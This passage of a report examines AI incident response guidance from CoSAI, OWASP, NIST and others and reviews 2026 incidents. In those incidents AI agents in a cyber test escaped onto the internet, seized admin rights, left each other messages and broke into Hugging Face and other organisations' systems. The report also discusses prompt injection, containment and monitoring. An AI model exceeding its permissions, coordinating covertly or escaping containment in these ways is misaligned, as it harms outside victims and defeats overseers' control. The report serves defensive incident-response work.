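| Investigate | Consulted | Accountable and responsible | Informed | Informed |
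| Take the model offline | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Informed |
| Communicate externally | Consulted | Informed | Accountable | Responsible |
| Write the review | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Consulted |

CoSAI's matrix gives the incident commander the final say on switching off a model, whereas OWASP proposes a separate model governance lead for that decision. Consulting lawyers first is reasonable for a planned shutdown but could delay the response to a leak. An organisation could let the commander act immediately and consult the lawyers afterwards. The matrix also leaves out the security analysts who would examine the intrusion, so larger teams will need to add columns. CoSAI tells organisations to adapt the matrix.

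### Later work by the coalition

CoSAI still listed the framework as version 1.0 in July 2026 and announced no new edition in its posts up to 25 September 2026. The coalition has instead published papers on related subjects, including MCP security in January 2026 and agent identities and permissions in April. In May it published an AI Shared Responsibility Framework, which expands on the incident framework's single paragraph about providers and customers.

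## What NIST's May 2026 workshop and other agencies added

While the industry coalitions wrote their guides, the US government gave NIST a similar job. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 includes an item on incident response, which aims to limit the damage to critical services and infrastructure when AI systems fail. NIST held a public workshop on 14 May 2026 and reported on it in November. NIST now plans to change SP 800-61, the guide from which OWASP and CoSAI took their phases.

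### The Action Plan's instruction to NIST

In their workshop slides, *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) quote the plan's instruction that NIST work with the AI and cybersecurity industries to ensure that standards, response frameworks, best practices and response teams' technical capabilities take account of AI. The plan's example of a technical capability is a fly-away kit, the equipment that a team packs in advance and takes to the site of an incident.

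NIST has carried out part of the Action Plan's recommendation. It consulted both industries at the workshop, and in October 2026 it joined NSA and CISA in publishing *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, a set of voluntary practices for handling AI agents that act outside their task. NIST counts the practices as progress on the recommendation, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. However, they are mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents. A new SP 800-61 would matter more to most response teams, which work for organisations that only use AI, but it was still a plan in November. NIST's other announced work consists of documents, meetings and exercises, and press accounts of it do not mention fly-away kits.

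A 2026 executive order directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (SI) in official documents. NIST's report on its AI incident workshop therefore has "SI Incident Management" in its title, although most of it covers the same ordinary AI systems as the earlier guides.

### Sorting incidents by the part AI plays

More than 400 people from government, industry, academia, standards organisations and civil society took part in the workshop. Raunak and Cihon proposed two categories of AI incident for them to discuss.

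| | AI under attack | Misuse or malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| Part that AI plays | Object: somebody compromises its security | Subject: its use or failure does harm |
| Working definition | CISA's, from the playbook of January 2025 | The development, use or malfunction of an AI system caused harm |
| Examples | Prompt injection, model theft, data poisoning, supply-chain compromise | Help with making a bioweapon, hallucinations, encouraging a user's delusions or self-harm |
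| Scope of NIST's planned work | Cybersecurity | Harm, particularly to national security and public safety |

The first definition counts an attack as soon as it endangers a system, even if defenders stop it, whereas the second counts a malfunction only after it has caused harm. If an agent misreads a request and starts to delete a customer database, but an engineer stops it before it does any harm, the malfunction does not count. The engineer may still have learned as much from it as a colleague who blocked an attack.

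It can also be hard to tell which category applies. Raunak and Cihon list model theft as an attack, but they list distillation (training a new model on an existing one's answers) as misuse when the purpose is to produce an uncensored version. Both can start with the same burst of queries, and a provider that notices the queries cannot see what the sender intends to do with the answers.

If NIST keeps to national security and public safety, the second category will also exclude many ordinary failures. For example, hallucination is one of the listed malfunctions, but the Air Canada chatbot's hallucination would not count because a lost refund does not threaten national security or public safety.

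Nelson, who presented possible changes to SP 800-61 at the workshop, sorted incidents differently and included defenders' use of AI. AI can be the target of an attack. Attackers can use it to deceive people, for example by writing more convincing phishing emails, and defenders can use it to run a honeypot, a decoy system that lures intruders. AI can also multiply either side's efforts, by carrying out an attack campaign autonomously or by detecting intrusions.

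Nelson points out that CISA's definition does not cover the use of AI for deception. If a company with no AI of its own receives phishing emails that a language model wrote, its responders can follow their usual phishing procedure. He asks what guidance SP 800-61 should give when only the attacker uses AI. He notes that another NIST document, the Cyber AI Profile, already has a section on thwarting such attacks. He also asks which actual incidents justify new guidance. This is a fair question because four of the five case studies in CoSAI's framework summarise research attacks.

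Kumakaw, in *Expect the unexpected*, slides from Google's Trust & Safety department, uses three classes:

- Cybersecurity incidents affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of any product.
- AI incidents concern a model's output, such as a hallucination or misinformation that someone generated with it.
- AI-connected cyber incidents are security incidents in which AI multiplies a familiar threat.

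Kumakaw puts prompt injection in the last class, alongside automated phishing, while Raunak and Cihon treat it as an attack on the AI. If a national database combined reports that used the two schemes, someone would have to reclassify one set before counting prompt injections. This is one reason workshop participants asked for consistent terms.

### Failures without an attacker

In-Q-Tel, a non-profit firm that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, published a guidebook on AI incidents in 2024, before any of the playbooks from CISA, OWASP and CoSAI. Brennen's workshop presentation, *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026), covered the guidebook and an earlier analysis of 169 AI incidents reported in the media between 1988 and 2021. About 95 per cent of those incidents involved no attacker.

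This percentage is a poor estimate of today's proportions. Journalists are more likely to hear about a discriminatory decision than about an attack that a company kept quiet, and the analysis ends before language models became widely used and prompt injection became common. But the share would have to have fallen very far for attacks to account for nearly all incidents, as a reader of OWASP's and CoSAI's procedures might assume they do.

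In-Q-Tel defines an AI incident as an event in which undesirable or unexpected behaviour of an AI system causes immediate or potential harm to people or property. Because potential harm counts, the engineer who saved the customer database would have an incident to report.

Brennen lists nine topics for an organisation's policy on AI incidents. Several are familiar from ordinary incident response, including who makes decisions, how to sort incidents by urgency and how to keep track of evidence. Another is "surveillance vs. interdiction", the choice between watching a system to learn more and stopping it. CISA's 2021 playbook describes a similar choice for intruders, where a hasty response may alert the attacker. In an ordinary malfunction, a faulty model cannot notice that it is being watched and change its methods. The only reasons to leave it running are to learn more or to keep the service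 available, and meanwhile it may harm more people. Organisations should therefore be quicker to stop a malfunction than to confront an intruder.

In-Q-Tel also runs 60-minute role-playing exercises. In one, a data scientist finds that a deepfake detection tool is biased while officials are using it to judge whether a video with serious geopolitical consequences is genuine. Isolating machines and changing passwords would not help, so participants have to decide whom to tell, whether anyone should rely on the tool's result, and what to use instead. They also need someone with the authority to overrule officials who want a quick answer.

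Google's slides describe a case in which the system may be working as intended. AI products increasingly tailor answers using what they know about a person, and a user who gets an unexpectedly personal answer may think someone has stolen their data. A responder first has to establish whether anyone else received the information. If nobody did, there is no breach to contain, and the company has to explain the feature or change it. But if the company treats every such complaint as a false alarm, it will miss any case in which the assistant did mix up two customers.

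Kumakaw divides the work in a serious incident into four parts. One person coordinates by assembling the teams and owning the response strategy. Somebody handles communication by maintaining a single live document of the agreed facts and notifying executives. A leader controls the response by setting priorities and creating new lines of work as needed. Somebody also handles connection by looking for the same problem in other products. This check matters particularly at a company such as Google, where a fault in one model may appear in search, email and a phone assistant on the same day, and three teams may investigate it separately.

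### Planning how to stop a system

It can take weeks to find out why an AI system went wrong, so Brennen recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before it goes into service, saying what to do with the system during that time. OWASP's example deadline of four hours for eradication in a critical incident looks optimistic by comparison.

In *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, Saul (2026) says that without such a plan, the customers his team at Amazon Web Services helps often improvise containment. He says this can do more damage than the attacker, for example when killing an agent corrupts data in other systems.

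Saul recommends preparing a decision tree for each component. It lists the ways to contain it (revoking its access, rolling it back, isolating it, disabling it or switching to a fallback), what each would cost the business and who may accept that cost. For the agency's leaking assistant, the options might look like this:

| Step | What it stops | Cost to the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the email tool | Further leaks by email, whatever the cause | Staff write their own emails |
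| Block the contractors' folder | The hidden instruction, if that was the cause | The assistant cannot answer from contractors' documents |
| Disable the service account | All the assistant's access to the file server | Other software using the account, such as a nightly backup, also stops |
| Switch off the assistant | Everything it does | Staff search for documents by hand, and unfinished tasks need checking |

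An agency could let the duty officer take the first two steps at any hour but require the owner of the backup to approve the third. Saul also wants teams to work out the harm of doing nothing. For the assistant, that harm is another client list sent to the wrong inbox, which is worse than losing the email tool.

The decision tree depends on knowing which accounts and keys the system uses. Saul says that AI systems create many that never appear in response teams' inventories, including service accounts, keys for calling other software, permissions that one agent grants another and credentials for the pipelines that build models. He recommends giving each a human owner and testing in advance how to revoke it. OWASP makes similar recommendations, but Saul also asks what part of the business would stop working when responders revoke the key, information that a technical inventory doesn't include.

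Saul proposes a telemetry reference card that links each business function to the questions an investigator would ask, the log that could hold the answers and the search to run. He says analysts should practise with it by retrieving the evidence for an invented incident. He also advises organisations to keep logs for at least their average time to detect an incident.

That average is too low a standard. Suppose an organisation found nine incidents after 10 days each and a tenth after 200. The average is 29 days, so a 30-day limit would satisfy Saul's test, but the organisation would have deleted the first 170 days of records from the tenth incident. It is safer to base the limit on the slowest detection the organisation wants to be able to investigate.

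Saul says the customers who respond fastest are those who prepared in these three areas, rather than those with more tools or bigger teams. He gives no figures, and Amazon sells logging and identity services. But his team sees incidents at many organisations, and most of the advice takes time and meetings rather than purchases.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, distinguishes three activities that discussions of AI incidents often treat as one. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) compares them as follows.

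| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | Exchange of knowledge relevant to safety | Formal notice to a designated authority | Containing, mitigating and recovering from an incident |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
| Timing | Continuous | After an incident, within a set period | As soon as somebody identifies an incident |
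| Direction | Between all parties | Usually from industry to the authority | Between all parties |
| Main participants | Industry, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

In these terms, CISA's January 2025 playbook is mostly about information sharing, the planned rule for critical infrastructure is about reporting, and OWASP and CoSAI deal mainly with response.

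The Forum itself handles only information sharing. Its members tell each other about vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks, threats such as methods of stealing models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as skill in cyberattacks. CISA's nine headings describe attacks and weaknesses, so they do not cover these capabilities. For example, if a developer found in testing that its new model could plan a serious cyberattack, other developers with similar models would want to know, even though no attack had happened.

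The Forum warns governments against three mistakes. One is designing information sharing so that it accidentally triggers a duty to report. For example, a company's lawyers might advise against telling a competitor about a new jailbreak if the message could serve as proof that the company knew of a reportable incident.

The Forum also objects to reporting deadlines too short for thorough analysis. Its members would have to meet the deadlines, so they have an interest in longer ones. But short deadlines are a real problem for AI incidents, where the first explanation may well be wrong. Waiting weeks for a careful analysis is also a problem, because the authority then cannot warn anyone in time. To meet both needs, a government could require a brief notice within hours, with the cause marked as unknown, and a full analysis later.

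A duty to report incidents can't replace the ability to respond to them. A 72-hour deadline ensures that an official eventually learns about an assistant that is leaking data, but it doesn't give anyone at the organisation the authority or skill to turn off the assistant's email access. The Forum advises governments to build on institutions that already know how to respond to incidents, which supports NIST's choice to amend SP 800-61 instead of starting again.

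### What participants said about agents

NIST published its account of the workshop, Internal Report (IR) 8621, on 2 November 2026. NIST's announcement, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), describes the report as a collection of stakeholders' views and key findings. These are the opinions of people with relevant experience, many of whom sell AI or security services, not test results.

Detection was one of the main concerns. ExecutiveGov reports that monitoring networks, individual machines and user accounts may not reveal a prompt injection, a change in a model's behaviour or an agent's unauthorised action. Participants therefore wanted "reasoning-layer telemetry", which records what happens inside the AI system between a request and an action. Only such records would show that the leaking assistant had read the contractor's document before it sent the email.

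CoSAI's 12 essential fields already include much of this, such as the prompt, the retrieved documents and the tool calls. They do not include the intermediate reasoning that some models write out before they answer. That reasoning could help an investigator, but it is generated text and may misstate the model's reasons, so the record of what the model read and did is stronger evidence.

Participants also found that isolating a single machine may not contain an agent, because agents can reach many tools and connected services. For example, an agent running on one server might use an email account, a cloud store and a payment service, and might have handed part of its task to a second agent elsewhere. If responders disconnect the first server, the second agent keeps working, and an attacker who has copied the first agent's access tokens (digital passes that software presents instead of a password)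 can still use them.

One alternative is what the report calls authorisation-scoped containment, in which responders revoke the agent's permissions instead of isolating the machine it runs on. In the example, they would revoke its permission to send email, read the cloud store and make payments, along with every permission it had passed to the second agent. To do this quickly, they need a record of those permissions and need to know how long revocation takes. Some services accept a token until it expires, even after an administrator has disabled the account, so an agent with a 12-hour token could keep working for up to 12 hours. Short-lived tokens reduce this risk and are easy to introduce before an incident.

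MeriTalk also reports a warning that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. An organisation might have to let software take the first containment step without human approval. This works best for steps that are easy to reverse, such as suspending an agent's right to make payments, because a false alarm would then delay payments by a few minutes.

Participants also said that the variable behaviour of AI systems makes incidents hard to reproduce. Organisations should account for this when writing procedures for reproducing and verifying incidents, which are on In-Q-Tel's list of policy topics. A procedure might set how many times to repeat a request before giving up, and require investigators not to close a case merely because the failure did not recur. Participants asked for better ways to preserve evidence and common formats for documenting it.

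Participants recognised a conflict between keeping full records for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. MeriTalk's account doesn't include a solution. An organisation could delete full records after a short time but keep the details that link them, such as times, document names and tool calls, for longer. It could then trace an old leak to its source, but might not be able to recover the words that caused it.

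### Evidence in other companies' hands

Outside model providers, resellers, cloud hosts and managed IT providers may control the logs, the model's documentation and the means of repairing it. Participants noted that how governments and companies buy AI can limit their access to these during an incident.

Suppose an agency buys an assistant from a reseller. A software company built the assistant on a model that it rents from a third company and runs on a fourth company's machines. If the assistant leaks a client list, the agency has a contract only with the reseller, which has no logs. The software company may have the tool calls, and the model provider may have the prompts, but neither has any obligation to the agency.

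Participants said contracts need to include audit rights, duties to notify customers of incidents, commitments to provide evidence and clear channels of communication. OWASP and CoSAI had already told organisations to settle responsibilities by contract, and the workshop extended this to the whole chain of suppliers. In the example, the reseller's promise to deliver evidence within a day is of little use unless the software company and the model provider have made the same promise. Before buying, the agency could insist that the reseller obtain those promises, which is easier for a large government department than for a small town.

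In September 2026, Senator Edward Markey introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act, which would create a five-member, non-regulatory federal board to investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging risks from AI and other technologies. The board could examine failures involving several companies, which would each be unlikely to publish a full account of their own part.

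### Two parts for SP 800-61

IR 8621 claims that the older incident response lifecycles "may fracture or be incomplete" when responders apply them to AI. NIST nevertheless intends to adapt SP 800-61. It is considering a Part A for cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and possibly a Part B for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. These parts match Raunak and Cihon's two categories, except that Part B would include the near miss with the customer database because it covers actions that "may cause harm".

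Part A is easier to write because its readers would be security teams that already use SP 800-61, and it could draw on CISA's definition, OWASP's procedures and CoSAI's telemetry list. Part B would need a broader readership. When a chatbot encourages a user to self-harm, the responders should include people who understand mental health and people who can change the product, and neither group is likely to be familiar with SP 800-61.

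Responders may not know at first which part applies, so NIST could give both parts the same opening steps for preserving evidence and limiting an agent's permissions.

If NIST keeps Revision 3's approach of listing outcomes, it might state in Part A that responders should be able to revoke an agent's permissions, but leave the method to OWASP, CoSAI or the organisation itself. A new edition would then help organisations check whether their playbooks were complete, but would not replace them.

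NIST plans several other pieces of work:

- guidance on incidents involving training and testing data, models, agents, infrastructure and the AI supply chain
- possible changes to SP 800-92, its guide to managing logs, to cover the history of models and forensic evidence
- a review of how its guidance on sharing information, including SP 800-150, should deal with technical evidence about AI
- common methods for tracing what an AI system did
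- a community of interest, a standing group that would exchange lessons and help to choose priorities, with workshops and tabletop exercises
- Task Group 8 of its AI consortium, in which organisations that develop or test very capable agents would discuss how to monitor and contain them

The road map also included a separate document of voluntary principles for agents that act outside their intended task during training and evaluation. NIST, NSA and CISA published practices on that subject in October, more than two weeks before IR 8621 came out, and members of Task Group 8 commented on them. NIST has set no deadlines for the rest of the road map, including both parts of SP 800-61, so an organisation that already uses AI agents would be unwise to wait for them.

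### Templates for smaller agencies

Towns and county agencies probably cannot write a response plan from scratch, and some of the most practical help comes from other local governments. The City of San José's *AI Incident Response Plan* is a template for public agencies. It draws on SP 800-61 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide to managing AI risks.

The template uses the same five phases as the executive summary of CoSAI's framework: preparation, detection and analysis, containment, eradication and recovery, and post-incident activity. It cites SP 800-61 under its 2012 title, so an agency that adopts the template will get the lifecycle that NIST replaced in April 2025. This does little harm by itself, since Revision 3 lets each organisation choose its own lifecycle.

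The template's description of the phases as sequential is more likely to mislead. Cichonski and colleagues expected teams to move back and forth between phases, and teams may have to do so more often with AI systems. An agency that blocks one poisoned document and moves on to recovery may see the assistant leak again the next day because a second copy was in another folder. The agency should add a line to the template telling staff to return to analysis when a leak recurs.

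Japan's AI Safety Institute has also produced a guide, the Incident Response Approach Book. Raunak and Cihon included it among the existing resources for participants to examine, alongside In-Q-Tel's guidebook, MITRE ATLAS and Revision 3 of SP 800-61.

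## How the playbooks fared in trials and in the incidents of 2026

Published tests of these guides are scarce. CISA tested a draft of its playbook in the 2024 exercises, but its announcement contained no findings, and NIST's workshop collected opinions rather than test results. Better evidence comes from a simulated trial of a similar framework, a few surveys, and several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents entered other organisations' systems.

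### One framework in simulated scenarios

Tuscano and Pagna Disso built GenAI-IRF, an incident response framework for generative AI, and described it in the *Journal of Cybersecurity and Privacy*. They used design science research, which involves building a tool for a practical problem and then evaluating it. They identified six recurring types of incident and wrote a structured playbook that follows NIST's SP 800-61 Revision 3, NIST's profile of generative AI risks, MITRE ATLAS and OWASP's Top 10. They then tested the framework in simulated scenarios and asked AI security practitioners from universities, finance and technology companies to review it.

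One finding was a kappa (κ) of 0.88, which measures how far people judging the same items agree beyond chance. Kappa is calculated as κ = (p − c) / (1 − c), where p is the share of items they agree on and c is the share they would agree on by chance. If the raters were sorting incidents into the six types and used each type equally often, c would be one in six, and a kappa of 0.88 would mean that they agreed on about 90 per cent of incidents. This is encouraging, given that NIST's and Google's speakers at the May workshop put prompt injection in different classes. It shows that people can apply one scheme consistently, though not that six types are enough for the incidents organisations actually have.

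Participants also gave the framework 86.4 on the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-statement questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. That is well above the average of about 68 across many products. Usability matters because people read playbooks under stress, but a playbook that is easy to follow can still leave out a step that a particular incident needs.

The most relevant result for security managers is that teams resolved incidents faster with GenAI-IRF than with baseline procedures. The abstract doesn't give the size of the improvement or the number of participants, so the difference could be a few minutes or several hours, and in a small sample it could be due to chance. The trial didn't test any of the published guides. It supports them only indirectly, because GenAI-IRF draws on some of the same material.

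Simulations are also limited because participants usually know they are dealing with an incident, and recognising one is often the hardest part of the real work. A harder trial would hide one genuine alert among a week of ordinary ones, give the same records to teams with and without a playbook, and compare how many in each group escalated it. In June 2026, OpenAI's responders faced roughly the same problem of spotting a genuine alert among ordinary ones.

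### Surveys of readiness

The survey figures closest to measuring readiness cover more than response plans. OWASP cites McKinsey's 2025 survey, in which fewer than half of organisations were working to reduce the security risks of generative AI. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a Deloitte survey in which 74 per cent of organisations expected to use AI agents at least moderately by 2027, while 21 per cent claimed to have a mature governance model for them.

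A governance model may consist mostly of approval forms, so a company could answer yes to Deloitte's question and still have nobody on duty at night with authority to disable an agent's email access. Meghnagi and colleagues think this is common. They believe most organisations have an inventory of AI systems, a policy on acceptable use and at best an approval process, but very few have a documented plan for what to do if they discover that a prompt injection has been working against their assistant for three weeks. This is plausible, but it is an impression rather than a measurement, and it comes from consultants, most of them at Deloitte, which sells advice on such matters.

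A direct survey question would also be hard to interpret. In a talk reported in TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era*, Craig Porter, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said that companies have no shared definition of an AI incident. If one company means a chatbot outage and another means an agent that pays the wrong supplier, both can truthfully say that they have an AI response plan. Porter also predicted that internal violations of company policy, rather than malicious attacks, would cause at least 80 per cent of unauthorised AI transactions. Attackers were also rare in In-Q-Tel's analysis of media reports.

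Survey answers would be more useful if the questions were more specific, such as who may switch off a given agent, how long that takes, and when somebody last tried it. Even then, a survey would only measure how many organisations have prepared. Evidence on whether preparation helps has to come from how incidents went.

### When each incident began and ended

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can find and exploit software flaws. Agents in the test got onto the public internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga, reports that by October OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions during training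 or testing. He counts more than 80 himself and estimates that about half of the incidents reached an outside party.

Times in the table are in UTC, and a dash marks a date that the article does not give.

| Incident | Began | Detected | Contained | Victim told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents take over a software server inside OpenAI | 26 June | Alert on 27 June; incident opened on 5 July | 5–6 July, but agents were back on the internet on 8 July | No outside victim; OpenAI told the server software's maker on 6 July |
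| OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face: week of 13 July. OpenAI: 20 July | Hugging Face: by 16 July. OpenAI: test runs stopped from 19 July | 20 July |
| Agents take over an OpenAI research cluster | 19 July | 19 July, 12:03 | From 17:37 the same day | No outside victim |
| OpenAI's agents enter the Medicare portal of Services Australia | — | — | — | 84 days after the breach |
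| An Anthropic model sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 72 days later | — | — |
| Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems | May | Confirmed about four months later | — | — |

The first three rows come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to help validate the findings. Hugging Face's own records provide a partial check. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 attacker actions between 9 and 13 July, which fits OpenAI's dates. The campaign began two days before the table's date for Hugging Face because the agents first went through other companies' systems.

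Outside researchers also examined the case, but their work covers little of the response because the period they studied ended on 13 July, six days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They give their scope as 26 June to 13 July, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July.

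The last three rows are much weaker evidence. They rest on the opinion article, whose author's company benefits if readers worry about such cases, and their dates are too incomplete to show how the time was spent.

### The alert of 27 June

On 27 June, a day after agents gained administrator rights on the software server, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious network scanning in its research environment. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the server to leave messages for one another and to reach other machines. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

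In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The server failed on 4 July and OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, but the people leading the response did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

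The guides already published would have helped with part of this. OWASP's definition of an incident includes "risk-elevating" outcomes, so agents using a server as a stepping stone would qualify before they harmed anyone. CoSAI lists rogue agents as a type of incident, whether or not there is an attacker. A team using either document would have had grounds to open an incident on 27 June.

But responders must still judge how urgent an incident is after opening it, and OWASP's severity matrix might have misled the team. On 27 June the models were performing well, the server was running, and responders knew of no stolen data. The team could in good faith have scored the incident low on all five of the matrix's dimensions. Meghnagi and colleagues suggest a better criterion: rate what a model could have reached as well as what it did. By that criterion, agents with a path out of a closed test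 network deserve a high score whatever they have done so far.

CoSAI's framework would not have given the team enough instructions, because none of its sample playbooks covers an agent that misbehaves without a prompt injection.

### A quick repair and a new way out

OpenAI's response on 5 July followed standard practice. Responders took the server offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route agents had used to gain administrator rights. A rebuilt server was running less than five and a half hours after OpenAI opened the incident, within the eight hours that OWASP's example allows for restoring service. OpenAI also reported the flaw to the software's maker on 6 July, as CISA asks companies to do with vulnerabilities that are not yet public.

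OpenAI resumed the cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.

A deadline for restoring service can therefore lead responders to make a repair that leaves the cause in place. The responders had treated the server as the compromised system and repaired it, but the repair did nothing to stop capable agents from looking for a way out, which was the cause of the trouble. CoSAI tells teams to try to reproduce an attack after a repair, but that test would probably have suggested that the repair had worked, because the rebuilt server blocked three attempts to reach outside addresses on 6 July.

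At NIST's May workshop, participants proposed revoking an agent's permissions instead of isolating a machine. OpenAI's experience suggests that this is necessary but may not be enough, because the agents went on to use access that nobody had granted them. Stopping the run is a more reliable first step against agents that search for flaws. This would have done little more than delay a test at OpenAI, but it would be more disruptive at a bank whose payment agent misbehaved.

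OpenAI has since tested its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning against the incident's records. It says the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The test is useful but favours the system, because OpenAI improved its monitoring methods using what it learned from the same incident. An alert also helps only if people respond to it well, and on 27 June the people who received the alert let the run continue.

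OpenAI's plans address this more directly. The company is developing software that ends a test if the person on call does not answer an alert quickly, and tools that let responders stop all tests of a given type across the company. It is also writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, such as attempts to get around boundaries or unauthorised coordination between separate runs. If the rules work, an employee will no longer have to decide alone at the weekend whether agents leaving notes for one another is serious.

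### Five and a half hours on 19 July

On 19 July the monitoring tool flagged unusual requests by accounts linked to the software server. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. OWASP's example allows 15 minutes to begin containing a critical incident.

The comparison is somewhat unfair, because OWASP's figure is an example that each organisation should adapt, and it applies once a team has rated an incident as critical. Responders must also have spent some of the five and a half hours working out what an odd request meant. But during those hours agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors, and created a new administrator account. One agent completed its assigned task three minutes before responders began to stop the runs.

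Responders who wait for a full explanation before acting will often act too late. For this reason, some of NIST's workshop participants wanted software to take the first containment step. OpenAI's responders could have suspended the tests first and investigated afterwards, since a suspended test can be restarted.

Eradication took much longer than the four hours in OWASP's example. In the first hours of 20 July, responders began rebuilding the research cluster, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and disabled 311 storage areas on the server the agents had used for messages. By 23 July OpenAI believed it had shut down all work involving the model family responsible for most of the breach, but it found and shut down another running copy on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

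OWASP and CoSAI both tell organisations to keep an inventory of their models. OpenAI's case is a reason to include not only the models that serve customers but also experimental versions, because a research laboratory can produce many experimental versions and each may behave like the one under investigation.

### Two investigations of the same break-in

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, says that staff detected the intrusion earlier that week. This was less than five days after agents first obtained secrets from its systems. According to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, the company closed the vulnerable routes, removed the intruders, rebuilt the affected systems and changed the stolen credentials. It also hired outside investigators and told the police.

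These are the steps in the stolen-password example, and Cichonski and colleagues recommended nearly all of them in 2012. Hugging Face did not need to know, to take them, that the intruder was an AI agent in a test that had gone wrong, or that nobody at OpenAI had intended the attack. An agent that nobody told to attack looks like any other intruder to the victim, and an ordinary playbook served Hugging Face reasonably well.

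To investigate, Hugging Face had to decode thousands of encrypted fragments that the agents had left behind. It used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. CoSAI had recommended AI tools for this kind of work. Meghnagi and colleagues note that a commercial model's safety rules may make it refuse to analyse malicious code. Running a model in-house also keeps the evidence inside the organisation. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have such a model ready.

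For several days OpenAI and Hugging Face were investigating the same events without knowing it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had exposed OpenAI's data. It connected the two investigations on 20 July, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an outside account used by the agents. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had come across the name of OpenAI's server.

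Preserving evidence before cleaning up, as CoSAI advises, therefore helped. If responders had simply deleted the files, OpenAI might have taken longer to learn whom its agents had attacked. The matching clues were a server name, an account and some credentials, and CISA's checklist has places for all three. OpenAI might have recognised the server's name sooner if Hugging Face had circulated it widely as soon as it was found, though the public record does not show when that was.

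OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, nine days after agents first took secrets from the platform. The Record notes that OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's own disclosure. OWASP's example deadlines do not cover warning an outside party whose systems an organisation's AI has entered, and CISA's AI playbook sets no deadlines at all. The guides are written mostly for organisations that are themselves victims and must inform their customers, suppliers and regulators. NIST, NSA and CISA addressed how to warn outside targets only in the practices they published in October.

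### Notices that arrive after the logs have gone

The other cases in the table took far longer. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach of the Medicare portal, and Google took about four months to confirm that Gemini had entered three companies' systems. The article does not separate the time OpenAI took to discover the Australian breach from the time it took to report it. Better monitoring would shorten the first delay, while giving someone a clear duty to report would shorten the second.

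Either way, a late warning leaves the victim little or no time to save its logs. According to the article, logs are typically kept for 90 days. A victim that hears after 84 days has six days to find and copy its records, and one that hears after four months has already deleted them. In the Philadelphia police case, Anthropic noticed after 72 days, so a warning sent that day would leave 18 days. Saul's advice to keep logs for at least the average time to detection does not help much here, because the delay depends on how quickly another organisation detects the attack, which the victim can neither measure nor improve.

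This also exposes a weakness in reporting deadlines. Under CISA's 2021 playbook, a US federal civilian agency must report within an hour of determining that an incident has occurred. The author lists State Department forms among the systems that agents affected. If the department never noticed and nobody told it, the hour would never begin. The guides' deadlines apply only after someone recognizes an incident, and in these cases nearly all the delay came before that.

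The article recommends that possible victims make their own preparations by keeping logs where agents cannot alter them, making their security contacts easy for AI developers to find, and writing notification terms into contracts with agent suppliers. A town council can do the first two. Contract terms would not have helped Services Australia or Hugging Face if the agents that entered their systems came from tests that neither organisation took part in.

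### Whether anyone used a guide

In describing its changes, OpenAI refers to its own AI Safety Incident Response Plan. It intends to add a procedure for models that act against their operators' intentions. The procedure will state which teams must take part and who decides whether to pause a system, notify others or return the system to service. OpenAI found that such behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incident. OWASP and CoSAI had already advised organisations to decide in advance who may switch off a model.

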